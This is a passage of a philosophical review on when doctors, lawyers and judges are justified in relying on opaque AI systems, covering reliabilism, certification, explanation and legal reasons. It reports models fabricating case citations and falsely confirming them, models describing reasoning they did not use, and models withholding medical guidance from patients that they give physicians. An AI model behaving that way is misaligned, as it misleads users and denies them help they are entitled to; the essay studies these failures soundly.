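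*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) illustrates this with a melanoma detector, an example from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. A dermatologist cannot follow the network's computation, but she knows that doctors detect melanoma mainly by its appearance and that developers trained the network on pictures of skin, so she has good reason to think the pictures contain the information the network needs. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that a face contains information about crime. If the dermatologist also knows that the training pictures came mostly from light-skinned people, she can be more careful when using the network on patients with darker skin.

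Durán says that transparency could not have justified the face classifier's outputs, because defending an output by citing the same functions that produced it would be circular. But he concedes in a note that a defender of post hoc explanations could use them to show that the network used nothing relevant to crime. A heat map concentrated on the mouth would have been a useful warning, at least to people who already knew that mouth shape has no bearing on guilt.

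However, accepted knowledge can be wrong, as the history of radical mastectomy shows. A network might also discover a sign of disease that no doctor knows about, and the sign's poor fit with current theory would count against it even though it was real. Durán allows for this possibility by imagining a version of BenevolentAI that finds drugs by data analysis alone, without built-in biomedical theory. He says researchers should not take its suggestions at face value, but could be justified in believing one after connecting it with what they know about the disease and running clinical trials.

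Many systems that read scans resemble this imaginary version more than the real BenevolentAI, because they learn from labelled images and have no theory of lung cancer programmed into them. Much of the justification for relying on them has to come from trials, so in these cases computational reliabilism comes close to London's position.

### How the stakes set the threshold

Computational reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, and Durán and Jongsma concede that a reliable output does not by itself justify a physician in acting on it. They want doctors to work with data scientists and to be trained in deliberating about such outputs.

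Schmidt and Blatt think the stakes matter earlier, when people decide whether a process is reliable enough to justify belief at all. The process must at least be right more often than wrong, but they would require a medical diagnostic tool to produce true beliefs at a much higher rate. Sullivan similarly holds in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that researchers should validate a model to a higher standard when mistakes about it could do harm.

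Schmidt and Blatt give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how costs can set a threshold for action. Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, M the harm of leaving it untreated, and N the harm of treating a healthy person. The expected harm of not treating is p × M, and the expected harm of treating is (1 − p) × N. Treatment is the better choice when the first is larger, which happens when:

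p > N / (N + M)

If a missed disease is nine times as bad as needless treatment, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), so the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. If needless treatment is nine times as bad as a missed disease, she should treat only above 90%. In the earlier example, a flag on a scan that the radiologist had read as clear was right about 35% of the time. That is well above the 10% needed to justify a cheap second scan if missing a cancer would be nine times as bad as scanning needlessly. It is far below the 90% needed to justify an operation if operating needlessly would be nine times as bad as missing a cancer.

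The calculation complicates Schmidt and Blatt's claim that higher stakes call for a higher threshold. If missing the disease would do more harm, the doctor should treat at a lower probability of disease, but she needs more confidence that the patient is healthy before sending the patient home. With a 10% threshold for treatment, she must be at least 90% sure. Schmidt and Blatt accept that false positives and false negatives may need separate limits, and a single accuracy figure would not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

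The formula also needs a probability that fits this patient, which a confidence score on a screen may not provide, and the patient's own view of the harms. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend who had finished a course of chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to have another round, saying that an AI system predicted it would significantly lower the risk of the cancer returning. They could not tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. She was also weighing how miserable the treatment had been, and the prediction did not settle how much that should count.

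### The person as part of the process

Durán and Formanek identified the reliable process with the computer simulation. Schmidt and Blatt also correct this, and hold that the person and the machine have to be reliable together. The machine's own accuracy still matters, and may be all that matters when no human is involved in the decision.

Their main example is a robot that maps radiation for the emergency services. Its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. The map also would not show that gamma rays can overlap with alpha or beta rays. A police officer who knows these limits will be cautious about an area that looks safe on the map, while an untrained officer might walk straight in.

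Durán's 2026 definition partly meets this objection, because his "algorithmic system" includes how people use and maintain the algorithm. A validation study therefore has to sample users as well as patients. If a trial tested the lung-scan system with experienced chest radiologists, its results may not apply to trainees on a night shift, even if the patients and scanners are the same. In law, a specialist in debt claims might notice that an answer had overlooked the client's written acknowledgement of the debt, but a client using the same system alone probably would not.

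### Institutional explanations and certification

Few doctors have the time or access to collect all this evidence themselves. Theunissen and Browning argue that the organisations that design and deploy a system owe doctors an institutional explanation. It would describe what the system is for, what assumptions and values went into it, how doctors took part in its design, how it performed in real clinics, and when its next audit is due. They compare this with surgery. Following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, they say that patients accept the consent form because they already trust the institution of medicine, with its long training, certification and peer oversight, rather than because the form itself reassures them.

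Theunissen and Browning apply the idea to the pneumonia models. Asthma would have topped a list of the factors behind a low-risk prediction, but doctors would have been as confused as before, because no single item in the data represented aggressive treatment. They would have learned from an institutional explanation that the predictions were based on each patient receiving their usual care.

Some facts about a diagnostic system emerge only when it is used in a clinic. Google built a system to detect diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on well-lit and perfectly centred images. In practice, many images were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the system often could not read them. It became a burden on the nurses who had to use it. Theunissen and Browning attribute the failure to the gap between the system's designers and its users.

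An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives when doctors knew very little. Eight months later, doctors knew much more, and the virus and the patients had changed. The original reasons for using the algorithm no longer held, and hospitals needed new tests of the algorithm to keep relying on it.

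The organisation explaining the system may also be selling it, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess systems against recognised standards. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" that lists the system's main components, how they interact, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about them. Certifiers would also check whether users had the right training, and might require something like a clinical trial. A doctor could then rely on the certificate without examining the system herself.

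But a certificate is only as good as the tests behind it. The FDA seldom bases its authorisation of an AI device on a trial of patient outcomes, so authorisation is much weaker evidence than a doctor might suppose. Schmidt and Blatt add that trust in certifiers is reasonable only where people are free to scrutinise them and expose misconduct.

### Team performance as one indicator

If the person and the machine form one process, it makes sense to measure how well they do together. Researchers call it complementarity when a person using an AI system makes fewer errors than either would alone. Suppose a radiologist misreads 10% of scans and the system misreads 8%. If she misreads 6% with its help, that is complementarity. If she misreads 9%, she has improved, but the patients would have done better if she had always followed the system.

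Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose treating a record of complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone, as one reliability indicator among others. On their account, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI system if the way the two work together is reliable. A record of complementarity is good evidence of that, especially if the gain is large and lasts through updates.

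Complementarity, where a human-AI team outperforms both partners working alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for justified reliance. If the system never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. A team that misreads 45% of scans achieves complementarity if its members misread 48% and 50% when working alone, but nobody should rely on it. Researchers can only calculate complementarity once they know the right answers, so a radiologist cannot use it to decide whether to trust her own reading of the scan in front of her or the system's. On average, human-AI teams in experiments have not beaten the better of the two partners.

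Ferrario and colleagues describe an example in which many indicators agree. A dermatologist reviews cases where she and the system disagree, consults colleagues and attends training. The company documents the system thoroughly and has published many studies of it, and the clinic regularly compares the accuracy of its doctors, the system and the two together. Her patients have much better reason to accept her diagnosis than complementarity alone could give them.

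Teamwork also takes extra effort. Ferrario and colleagues count a gain as efficient only if it exceeds λ × c, where c is the extra effort and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of effort that the institution considers worthwhile. If a hospital wants at least 0.3 percentage points of improvement for each extra minute per scan, then reducing errors from 8% to 6%, a gain of 2 points, justifies four extra minutes (which require 1.2 points) but not ten (which require 3).

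They give a legal example in which the extra effort is rarely worthwhile. A forensic examiner uses a voice-recognition tool to compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. She and the tool usually agree, so combining their judgements improves accuracy only slightly, while each additional check needs documentation that can withstand cross-examination and may delay a hearing. The laboratory's reliability depends mainly on its rules about which recordings the tool can handle, when to give no answer, and how colleagues review the work. A court could have good reason to accept the results even though the examiner and the tool together are hardly more accurate than the better of the two alone.

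### Whether the inside of the system matters too

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, objects that a technology's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. A thermometer, for example, is accurate because of how the liquid behaves in the glass, and a calibration certificate only records that accuracy. Similarly, if a distinguished team builds a bad diagnostic system, the team's reputation won't make the system any better. Alvarado also questions how reliability is supposed to pass from external indicators to a system's outputs, and raises the problem of errors whose causes nobody can see.

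The thermometer example is a problem for the view that the indicators make a system reliable. It is much less of a problem if the indicators are only evidence of reliability, as Ferrario and colleagues say of complementarity, because a certificate can be excellent evidence that a thermometer is reliable even for someone who has never looked inside one. Ferrario and colleagues reply to Alvarado that access to a system's internal properties can also contribute to its reliability but is often optional, and that monitoring and review can deal with errors. Durán and Jongsma are less clear about whether transparency is necessary. As Ferrario and Loi noticed, they write both that more transparency is "not always necessary" and that transparency is necessary but not sufficient.

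Monitoring works best when errors are discovered quickly. A patient with a missed fracture will probably be back within days, but a slow-growing tumour may go unnoticed for years, and a client who wrongly drops a claim may never find out. Some errors are also too rare to affect the statistics. Durán reports Humphreys's concern that a system can be right almost every time and still make occasional mistakes so serious that they should change what people think of it. If the lung-scan system cleared a scan with an obvious large tumour, its measured accuracy would barely change, but the radiologist would want to know whether it might happen again. She might not be able to find out from outside evidence, because there could be too few similar cases to estimate how often the error occurs.

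Schmidt and Blatt partly agree with Alvarado. They accept that certifiers need some basic information about a system's inner workings to anticipate where its errors will come from, so they ask for the construction model. The pneumonia project supports this view, since the researchers found the asthma rule by reading a model.

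## The view that the professional needs an explanation or understanding

Schmidt and Blatt's certifiers would look inside a system so that doctors don't have to. Some philosophers think the professional needs more than this, but they disagree about what. Some want an explanation of the output, such as why the system flagged a particular scan. Others want the professional to understand the case well enough to explain her own decision, even if nobody can explain the system. Still others want the machine itself to understand, because that would be evidence that its good answers are more than luck.

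### Explaining the output

Holm defends the Explanation View, with post hoc explanations in mind. He assumes that the system has passed its tests and asks whether a clinician also needs to know why it produced its output.

Holm's argument starts from evidence-based medicine, in which doctors are meant to combine the best research with their own expertise and the patient's values. Under the related ideal of shared decision-making, doctor and patient deliberate together using the same information. Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It ranks the removal of both breasts first and lists the likely side effects. If she asks why this would be better than the alternatives, her doctor can only reply that the system is very accurate. Holm thinks that is not enough for a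 shared decision.

The example is persuasive, but the woman's question is ambiguous. She might want to know why the system ranked the operation first, or why the operation would be good for her. If the system's explanation is that she carries a gene that greatly raises the risk of cancer in the other breast, it answers both questions, because doctors know what such a gene does. A list of numerical weights would partly explain the ranking but not why the operation would be good for her. Her doctor might also be able to explain the operation's benefits from clinical trials, without knowing how the system works. She also needs to know what criterion the system used to rank treatments. If it ranked them by expected years of life and she cares more about avoiding major surgery, she may prefer a different treatment from the one it ranked first. The developer could supply that information without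 explaining any individual output.

Holm accepts that validation may sometimes be enough, but requires an explanation when doctor and patient should decide together. On this view, the radiologist could perhaps order a cheap second scan on the basis of the flag alone, but she would owe the patient an explanation of the flag before recommending surgery.

Post hoc explanations may not meet the requirement. A heat map does not show which features of the highlighted part of a scan mattered, and the radiologist will probably assume that the system used the features she would have used. Holm replies that accompanying text could fill this gap. Critics also object that a post hoc explanation only imitates the model, so it may include reasons that had no effect on the output. Holm compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which falsely treats gas molecules as points that do not attract one another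 but correctly predicts that heating a sealed tank will raise the pressure inside.

Scientists rely on the gas law because they have tested its predictions and learned where they fail. Explanation methods need similar tests, and Holm agrees that meeting this standard is the real challenge. For instance, someone could cover the highlighted part of the scan and see whether the flag disappears. Written explanations need testing too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) warns that the step-by-step reasoning a language model displays can look like clinical reasoning while leading doctors away from the evidence about their own patient.

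Even a faithful explanation of the model may be a poor guide to treatment. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that a medical explanation should help doctors see what they could change to make the patient better. A heat map does not do this, because it shows only a correlation between a region and an output. They prefer a pneumonia detector that produces a copy of the patient's chest X-ray with a small change that would have reversed the diagnosis. They also want explanations to suit their audience and researchers to test how explanations affect trust.

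The altered X-ray is more informative than a heat map, but it still shows only what would change the model's output, not what would change the patient's health. For the pneumonia models, an accurate explanation of this kind would have shown that a patient with asthma would have had a higher predicted risk without the asthma. A doctor who took that as a fact about the disease would conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

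### Why an accurate model may not benefit patients

The case for interpretable systems can also rest on their effects. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits and do not want to ban them, but they object to a blanket preference for whichever model is most accurate. Whether a diagnosis helps a patient depends on what people do with it, and people often reject algorithms they find opaque, even when following them would give better results. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the field and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake.

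Suppose again that 2,000 of a hospital's patients have a disease, and that patients go untreated if their doctors ignore a correct flag.

| | Opaque system | Interpretable system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% |
| Patients rightly flagged | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Share of those flags that doctors act on | 80% | 95% |
| Patients treated | 1,520 | 1,710 |

Doctors using the less accurate system treat 190 more patients. The opaque system would match that only if doctors acted on 90% of its correct flags.

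Hatherley and colleagues draw two conclusions from the gap between accuracy and benefit. The first is that developers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if doctors' preference for them is mere prejudice, because a system that doctors refuse to use helps nobody. The second is that the preference may be reasonable. In one study they cite, some pathologists saw the system's job as pointing out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For these pathologists, knowing why the system flagged an area could be worth more than a small gain in accuracy.

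Seeing an AI system's reasoning can also change how a doctor thinks. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a study of clinicians who used a system that displayed its reasoning. One doctor usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, but the system gave weight to sodium and the hormone PTH. She said this had "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to consult the literature. When the displayed reasoning was medically implausible, clinicians quickly lost trust in the system. They also knew things the system could not record, such as swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state. A doctor who can see which factors a system used can tell that these are missing.

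London would choose between two such systems by running a trial of patient outcomes, but hospitals usually have to choose without one. Hatherley and colleagues give those hospitals a good reason not to favour the more accurate model automatically, though they do not show that every user needs an explanation. Their argument would fail if explanations made doctors more likely to follow bad advice as well as good, and only experiments can show whether they do.

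### From the model to the decision

Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish an explanation, which describes how a reasoner reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. If the radiologist disagrees with a flag, a list of the pixels that produced it gives her little reason to change her mind.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that justification is what matters, and that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. They imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donor organs that weighs all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chance by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Nobody should trust this rule, even though everyone can understand it. They compare justifying an algorithm's decision to the work of an appeal judge, who asks whether the trial judge's stated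 reasons are sound and does not try to discover the trial judge's true motives.

The sports car example shows that understanding a rule is not enough to make it trustworthy. Understanding is still useful, because people who understand the rule can see what is wrong with it and have it changed. If an opaque system had the same fault, the fault might barely show in its overall results, because few patients drive red sports cars.

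*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the fullest argument for explaining decisions. Buijsman's subject is normative justification, and he does not claim that a justified belief requires an explanation. He reads London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma as assuming that a procedure is acceptable if it leads to the right outcome often enough. In the usual example, a fair criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the procedure can still be just if it generally convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. Buijsman accepts this standard for the sake of argument and argues that it favours explanations.

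He begins by noting that a human usually makes the final decision in high-stakes work, so an accurate model improves the outcome only if that person relies on it appropriately. He cites experiments in which people ignored a system much more accurate than they were, and others in which they stopped thinking for themselves. Current explanation methods have done little to help, but he suspects this is because they don't give people any real understanding of the system.

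Buijsman then considers how institutions correct their mistakes over time. When an error harms a patient, the hospital needs to find out why it happened and who should fix it. If the doctor simply followed the system, and nobody knows why the system was wrong, the hospital may be unable to do so. Sometimes the cause is easy to guess. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, presumably because of its shape and colour. The causes of subtler errors can't be guessed this way. Buijsman admits that expecting explanations to help may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can often do little except retrain a model. The pneumonia project supports his case better than the Tesla error does, since Caruana's team could fix the asthma fault by redrawing one graph.

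People affected by a decision must also be able to contest it. They may object that the data were wrong, that something was missing, or that the reasoning was bad. To correct the data, they need only know which data the system used, but to challenge the reasoning they need to know what it was. A hospital or insurer could publish the system's goals and error rates, which would let people object to the system as a whole. That would not help someone who accepts the system but thinks it went wrong in their own case.

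Other philosophers defend contestability without appealing to better outcomes. According to Buijsman, Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which includes presenting their interests, planning around the rules that govern them, and having mistakes corrected. Lazar argues that AI systems cannot legitimately exert power over people without explanations. These arguments are strongest when an institution refuses something, such as an insurance claim, and weaker for a diagnosis, because disputing a diagnosis doesn't change whether the patient has a tumour. A patient who doubts the diagnosis needs a second opinion or another test more than a chance to rebut the reasoning.

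Buijsman thinks that nobody can yet explain opaque AI systems properly, so requiring every high-stakes system to be explainable would force hospitals to stop using opaque ones. To avoid this, he requires an explanation of the decision rather than the model. The people responsible must be able to explain their decision without citing the opaque output. He therefore advises against systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because they leave a human only to approve or reject it. He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based objection to it.

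### A diagnostic workflow with an opaque model

One of Buijsman's examples is an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than giving a verdict on whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors run the tests, interpret the results themselves, and can explain their diagnosis from those results. In another example, from breast cancer screening in Sweden, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a scan, further tests followed. This arrangement detected more cancers with less work.

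A hospital could organise its lung scans along the same lines:

1. The radiologist reads the scan and records her finding before she sees any output.
2. The AI system reads the same scan separately.
3. If either of them flags it, the patient has a second, more detailed scan.
4. Another radiologist reads the second scan without help from the system, and orders a biopsy if it looks suspicious.
5. The doctors base the diagnosis on the second scan and the biopsy.

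If the biopsy finds cancer, the doctor can show the patient the result and a second pathologist can check it, without anyone having to explain the AI system. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the system flagged 550 scans that the radiologist had cleared, and 190 of them came from patients with cancer. The workflow would therefore find about one extra cancer for every three extra scans, if the second scan and the biopsy reveal it.

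The workflow still relies on the opaque model. The other 360 patients are healthy and come back only because the system flagged them, and the hospital cannot tell them what the system detected. It can tell them that about a third of such flags are right, which is the kind of reason London recommends. Another 10 patients have cancer, but both the radiologist and the system cleared them. They have no further test to discuss and may not learn of the mistake for years. The workflow relies on unexplained judgements only for a decision where a false alarm does fairly little harm, not for the diagnosis or the treatment.

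Buijsman allows something similar in his example of an insurer whose system pays straightforward claims automatically and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. The system's reliability justifies the automatic approvals, and only the rejections need a human explanation, since nobody contests a payment.

Other uses don't fit this pattern. A system might predict how long a patient will live, or find a sign of disease that no existing test can confirm. If the doctor cannot reach the same conclusion independently, they will have to cite the system's output to explain any decision based on it. The sepsis system has a subtler limitation. Doctors can explain a diagnosis from the tests they ran, but they may never learn that the system failed to suggest a useful test. Buijsman therefore says that his proposal assumes doctors remain good at choosing tests themselves.

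### Understanding in the machine

A doctor may consult an AI model because the case is strange and she has run out of ideas. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that she then cannot avoid asking whether the model understands the disease. By this they mean whether it has grasped how the causes, symptoms and treatments are connected, or is only repeating medical language.

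On this view, a model's track record is not enough to justify relying on it for a particular patient. A model might score 95% on a test of diagnosis by using shortcuts that happen to work on the test cases. *Beyond Accuracy* examined two benchmarks where the researchers knew which features were causes, and found that accurate models could still base confident predictions on irrelevant features. A doctor could check the model's record on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on what disease the patient has, which she is still trying to find out. She needs evidence that the way the model reached correct diagnoses in past cases will also work for this patient.

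She can look for this evidence by asking further questions. If the model proposes a rare disease, she can ask how it usually develops, what complications to expect and which treatment should work, and check whether the answers fit together. She can also check that the diagnosis stays the same when she rephrases the case and changes when she alters an important symptom. Doctors already do some of this. Physicians interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) named the logical coherence of the diagnostic inquiry as a key criterion for judging a model's analysis of a case, although they treated the correctness of the diagnosis as decisive.

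How much such probing is worth depends on how often a wrong diagnosis would survive it. Suppose the doctor initially gives the proposed diagnosis a 60% chance of being right, and that 90% of right diagnoses would pass her questions. If 60% of wrong ones would pass too, then after a pass the probability is:

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.54 / 0.78 ≈ 69%

If only 10% of wrong diagnoses would pass, the probability rises to about 93%. A fluent model can give a coherent textbook account of the wrong disease, so general questions about the disease are weak tests. Questions about this patient, such as which of her symptoms the diagnosis fails to explain, are harder to answer by reciting a textbook.

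Researchers can sometimes look for understanding directly. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. When the researchers traced the computation, they found that the described symptoms activated an internal representation of preeclampsia, which in turn activated representations of its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model's leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which would suggest a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder. This is good evidence that, at least in this case, the model reached its answer through the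 diagnosis, and not merely because the words for these symptoms often occur together.

Conversation is less revealing, because a model may use different internal mechanisms to explain a task and to perform it. Queloz and Beckmann call such models "polyphonic", meaning that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how, it described the method children learn at school. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, then completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". Afterwards it correctly said that the two words do not rhyme. A good explanation is decent evidence that a person can do the task, but it was much weaker evidence for these models.

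Giving the same answer repeatedly does not prove good reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six mostly small or older models on 150 medical exam questions, removing one at a time the findings each model had cited for its answer. The answer changed only 23% of the time, and the models that answered most consistently tended to be least affected. The test is crude, because a good doctor who sees five signs of a disease would often give the same diagnosis with four, so an unchanged answer does not show that the missing sign had played no part.

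Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a case when its internal mechanisms mirror the relevant facts well enough to be reliable, the case activates them correctly, and they control the answer. They hold that such understanding gives a user some reason to trust the output, though other evidence can outweigh it. Machine understanding in this sense works much like other indicators of reliability, except that it is found inside the system. It matters most when a case is unlike those the model has been tested on. For a routine lung scan, a good trial on similar patients can provide evidence of reliability instead.

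### Three conditions for generative AI

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, turn from the machine to its relationship with the user. Their subject is generative AI, which produces open-ended text that people may treat like the word of an expert. They ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. Accuracy is not enough, in their view, and they add three conditions:

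- Epistemic humility. The system must signal the limits of its competence in a way the user can act on, and must keep doing so when the user questions it.
- Epistemic access. Users must be able to inspect the basis of an output, see whether the evidence supports it, and contest it.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice. The system must treat users and affected communities as people whose knowledge and experience count, whatever their status or identity.

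Karnatak and colleagues hold that each condition is necessary, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Clear warnings about uncertainty, for example, do not help a user who has no way to check the answer.

Their example of failed humility is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two American lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had said they were. A better first answer would not have been enough if the system still wrongly confirmed the cases when the lawyer asked about them. On access, they point out that a link to a real case is of little use if the case does not support the claim and the lawyer has no time to check.

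Their example of epistemic injustice comes from IatroBench, a test of how AI models respond to medical questions. The models gave more complete guidance when the same clinical facts came from a physician instead of a patient. A psychiatrist asking how to safely reduce a drug's dose got detailed instructions, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral.

Users can also misinterpret a system's signals about its limits. Karnatak and colleagues describe a research assistant for development policy that initially drew on about 50 reports and declined to answer 40–70% of questions. Users took these refusals as a sign that the assistant was poor. After its library grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of questions, and users began to treat a refusal as useful information about the evidence.

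### What a thermometer shows

These conditions are not necessary for justified reliance on every source, since an ordinary thermometer does not meet them. Suppose a nurse takes the temperature of a patient who is having chemotherapy, and a simple glass thermometer reads 39°C. The thermometer gives no warning if the patient has just had a hot drink, gives no evidence for its reading, and cannot recognise anyone as a source of knowledge. But if it is accurate and the nurse has used it properly, she is justified in believing that the patient has a fever and in calling a doctor.

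Karnatak and colleagues might reply that their framework covers generative AI and applies less to systems that supply only low-stakes data. But the stakes of this reading are high, because an infection can quickly kill a patient whose immune system chemotherapy has weakened. They also allow that a classifier may fall within the framework when people treat its output as evidence, as the nurse treats the reading. A better reply is that a thermometer does not make fluent claims that might make her less cautious. That explains why chatbots need more safeguards, but it does not show that justified reliance always requires all three conditions.

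The thermometer example suggests a weaker version of the humility condition. The nurse needs to know the instrument's limits, but she can learn them in training because they are few and don't change from patient to patient. A language model may answer one legal question perfectly and cite a nonexistent case in answer to the next. Training can't tell the lawyer in advance which answers will be wrong, so she needs a warning at the time much more than the nurse does. She can do without the warning if she checks every cited case in a reliable database, but then she is relying on the database.

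Access to the basis of a judgement is also less necessary for justified belief than it seems. The nurse cannot inspect the basis of the reading, but she can take the temperature again with another thermometer. Similarly, the radiologist can order a second scan even if she cannot inspect the basis of the flag. Where no independent check is possible, strong evidence of reliability might still justify a belief. However, a patient may be owed the chance to contest a treatment decision even if the doctor's belief is well founded, so the part of the condition about contesting decisions belongs mainly to normative justification.

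The condition about epistemic injustice is the hardest to defend as a requirement for justified belief. The patient who received the generic referral may have been treated unfairly and left without help, but was still justified in believing that a doctor could advise on the dose. Unfairness does affect justification when it makes answers less accurate, as when a system discounts a symptom because of who reports it. A system can also mislead the patient if it withholds guidance that it would have given a psychiatrist and does not say so, because the patient may wrongly conclude that there is no safe way to reduce the dose at home.

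## The view that a legal judgement needs the right reasons

A hospital can check a suspected cancer with a biopsy, but lawyers have no comparable test for a disputed point of law. Some philosophers also hold that a judge must reach the correct outcome for the right kind of reasons. If they are right, an AI system could agree with the best judges in every case and still be unfit to replace them.

### Why accuracy is hard to define in law

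*Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) sets out the choices a judge has to make to reach an answer. In the case of the old unpaid debt, the judge must decide which country's courts can hear the claim and, separately, which country's law applies to it. The judge must also find the version of the statute that was in force at the relevant time and check whether a special law for consumers displaces the general one. If an earlier judgment seems to decide the point, the judge must work out which part is the binding rule and which parts are passing remarks, because courts do not label them. A system that made five such choices, each correctly 95% of the time and independently of the others, would get all five right only about 77% of the time.

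Competent lawyers would usually agree on most of those choices, but much of the law is less definite. Legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" so that courts can decide case by case, and two good judges may apply them differently to the same facts. A judge, unlike a scholar, must also reach a decision even when the law is unclear. An AI system might achieve an excellent accuracy score by declining to answer hard questions, but it could not do a judge's work that way.

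Developers can measure agreement with human judgements instead, but the result depends on what they ask people. The computer scientist Aparna Balagopalan and others found that people were less likely to say that a social media post broke a rule against hate speech than to say that it contained hate speech (described in Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*). A system trained on people's answers about whether posts contain hate speech would therefore flag posts that people would not say broke the rule.

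### Predicting, stating and deciding

The lawyer who asks about the debt may want to know what a court would do or what the law says, and the answers can differ. In many legal systems, a court applies a time limit only if the debtor raises it. If 100 creditors sue after the limit has passed and only 20 of the debtors raise it, the creditors win the other 80 cases. A system that always predicts a win for the creditor is then right in 80% of cases. A system that classifies every claim as out of time is right about the law in all 100, but is a poor guide to who will win. The pneumonia models had the same problem, because they correctly predicted what happened to asthmatics under the usual care but were misleading about anything else.

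The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law in 1897 as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". This definition suits a lawyer advising a client, but a judge cannot settle a case by forecasting her own ruling. If a claim was filed after the time limit, she has to treat that as a reason to dismiss it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later criticised Holmes along these lines.

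Some judges and scholars want to use language models to state the law, for instance by asking ChatGPT what a word in a contract or statute means. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the hope that a model's answers will provide objective evidence of a legal text's meaning and so leave less to the judge's discretion.

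### The syntax monster

Better models might overcome such practical objections. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's own argument is meant to hold however good the models become, and it starts with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett imagined Martians who know physics so well that they can predict the closing prices on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without knowing what a broker is. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which predicts future texts from patterns in past ones. Given the parties' documents, it can produce, word for word, the judgment a human judge would have written.

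Suppose the monster takes over as judge and rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asked why he ought to pay, the monster's honest answer would be that certain patterns of characters occur with certain frequencies in other texts. This answer doesn't offer him a reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave "with a chuckle", just as he could if a human judge explained a harsh ruling by saying that she had missed lunch.

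The judgment contains legal reasons because the monster has copied what a human judge would have written. But those reasons are part of the predicted text and played no role in producing it. In Ebrahimi Afrouzi's terms, the decision lacks a normative rationale, meaning a basis that could at least be offered as a justification. This is a low standard, since the rationale need not be a good one. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because "there is a rule" is the right sort of answer to Tom's question.

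Ebrahimi Afrouzi then extends the argument from the monster to AI. All current and foreseeable AI systems, on this account, produce their outputs from correlations, and a correlation is not a reason why anyone ought to do anything. They therefore cannot give valid legal decisions in any legal system worth having. The argument doesn't assume that AI makes mistakes, lacks consciousness or fails to understand language. It would also rule out some existing practices, such as payment orders that a judge copies from a computer program. It would still allow breathalysers and traffic lights, because the law requires drivers to stop at a red light, and the light only indicates when they must do so.

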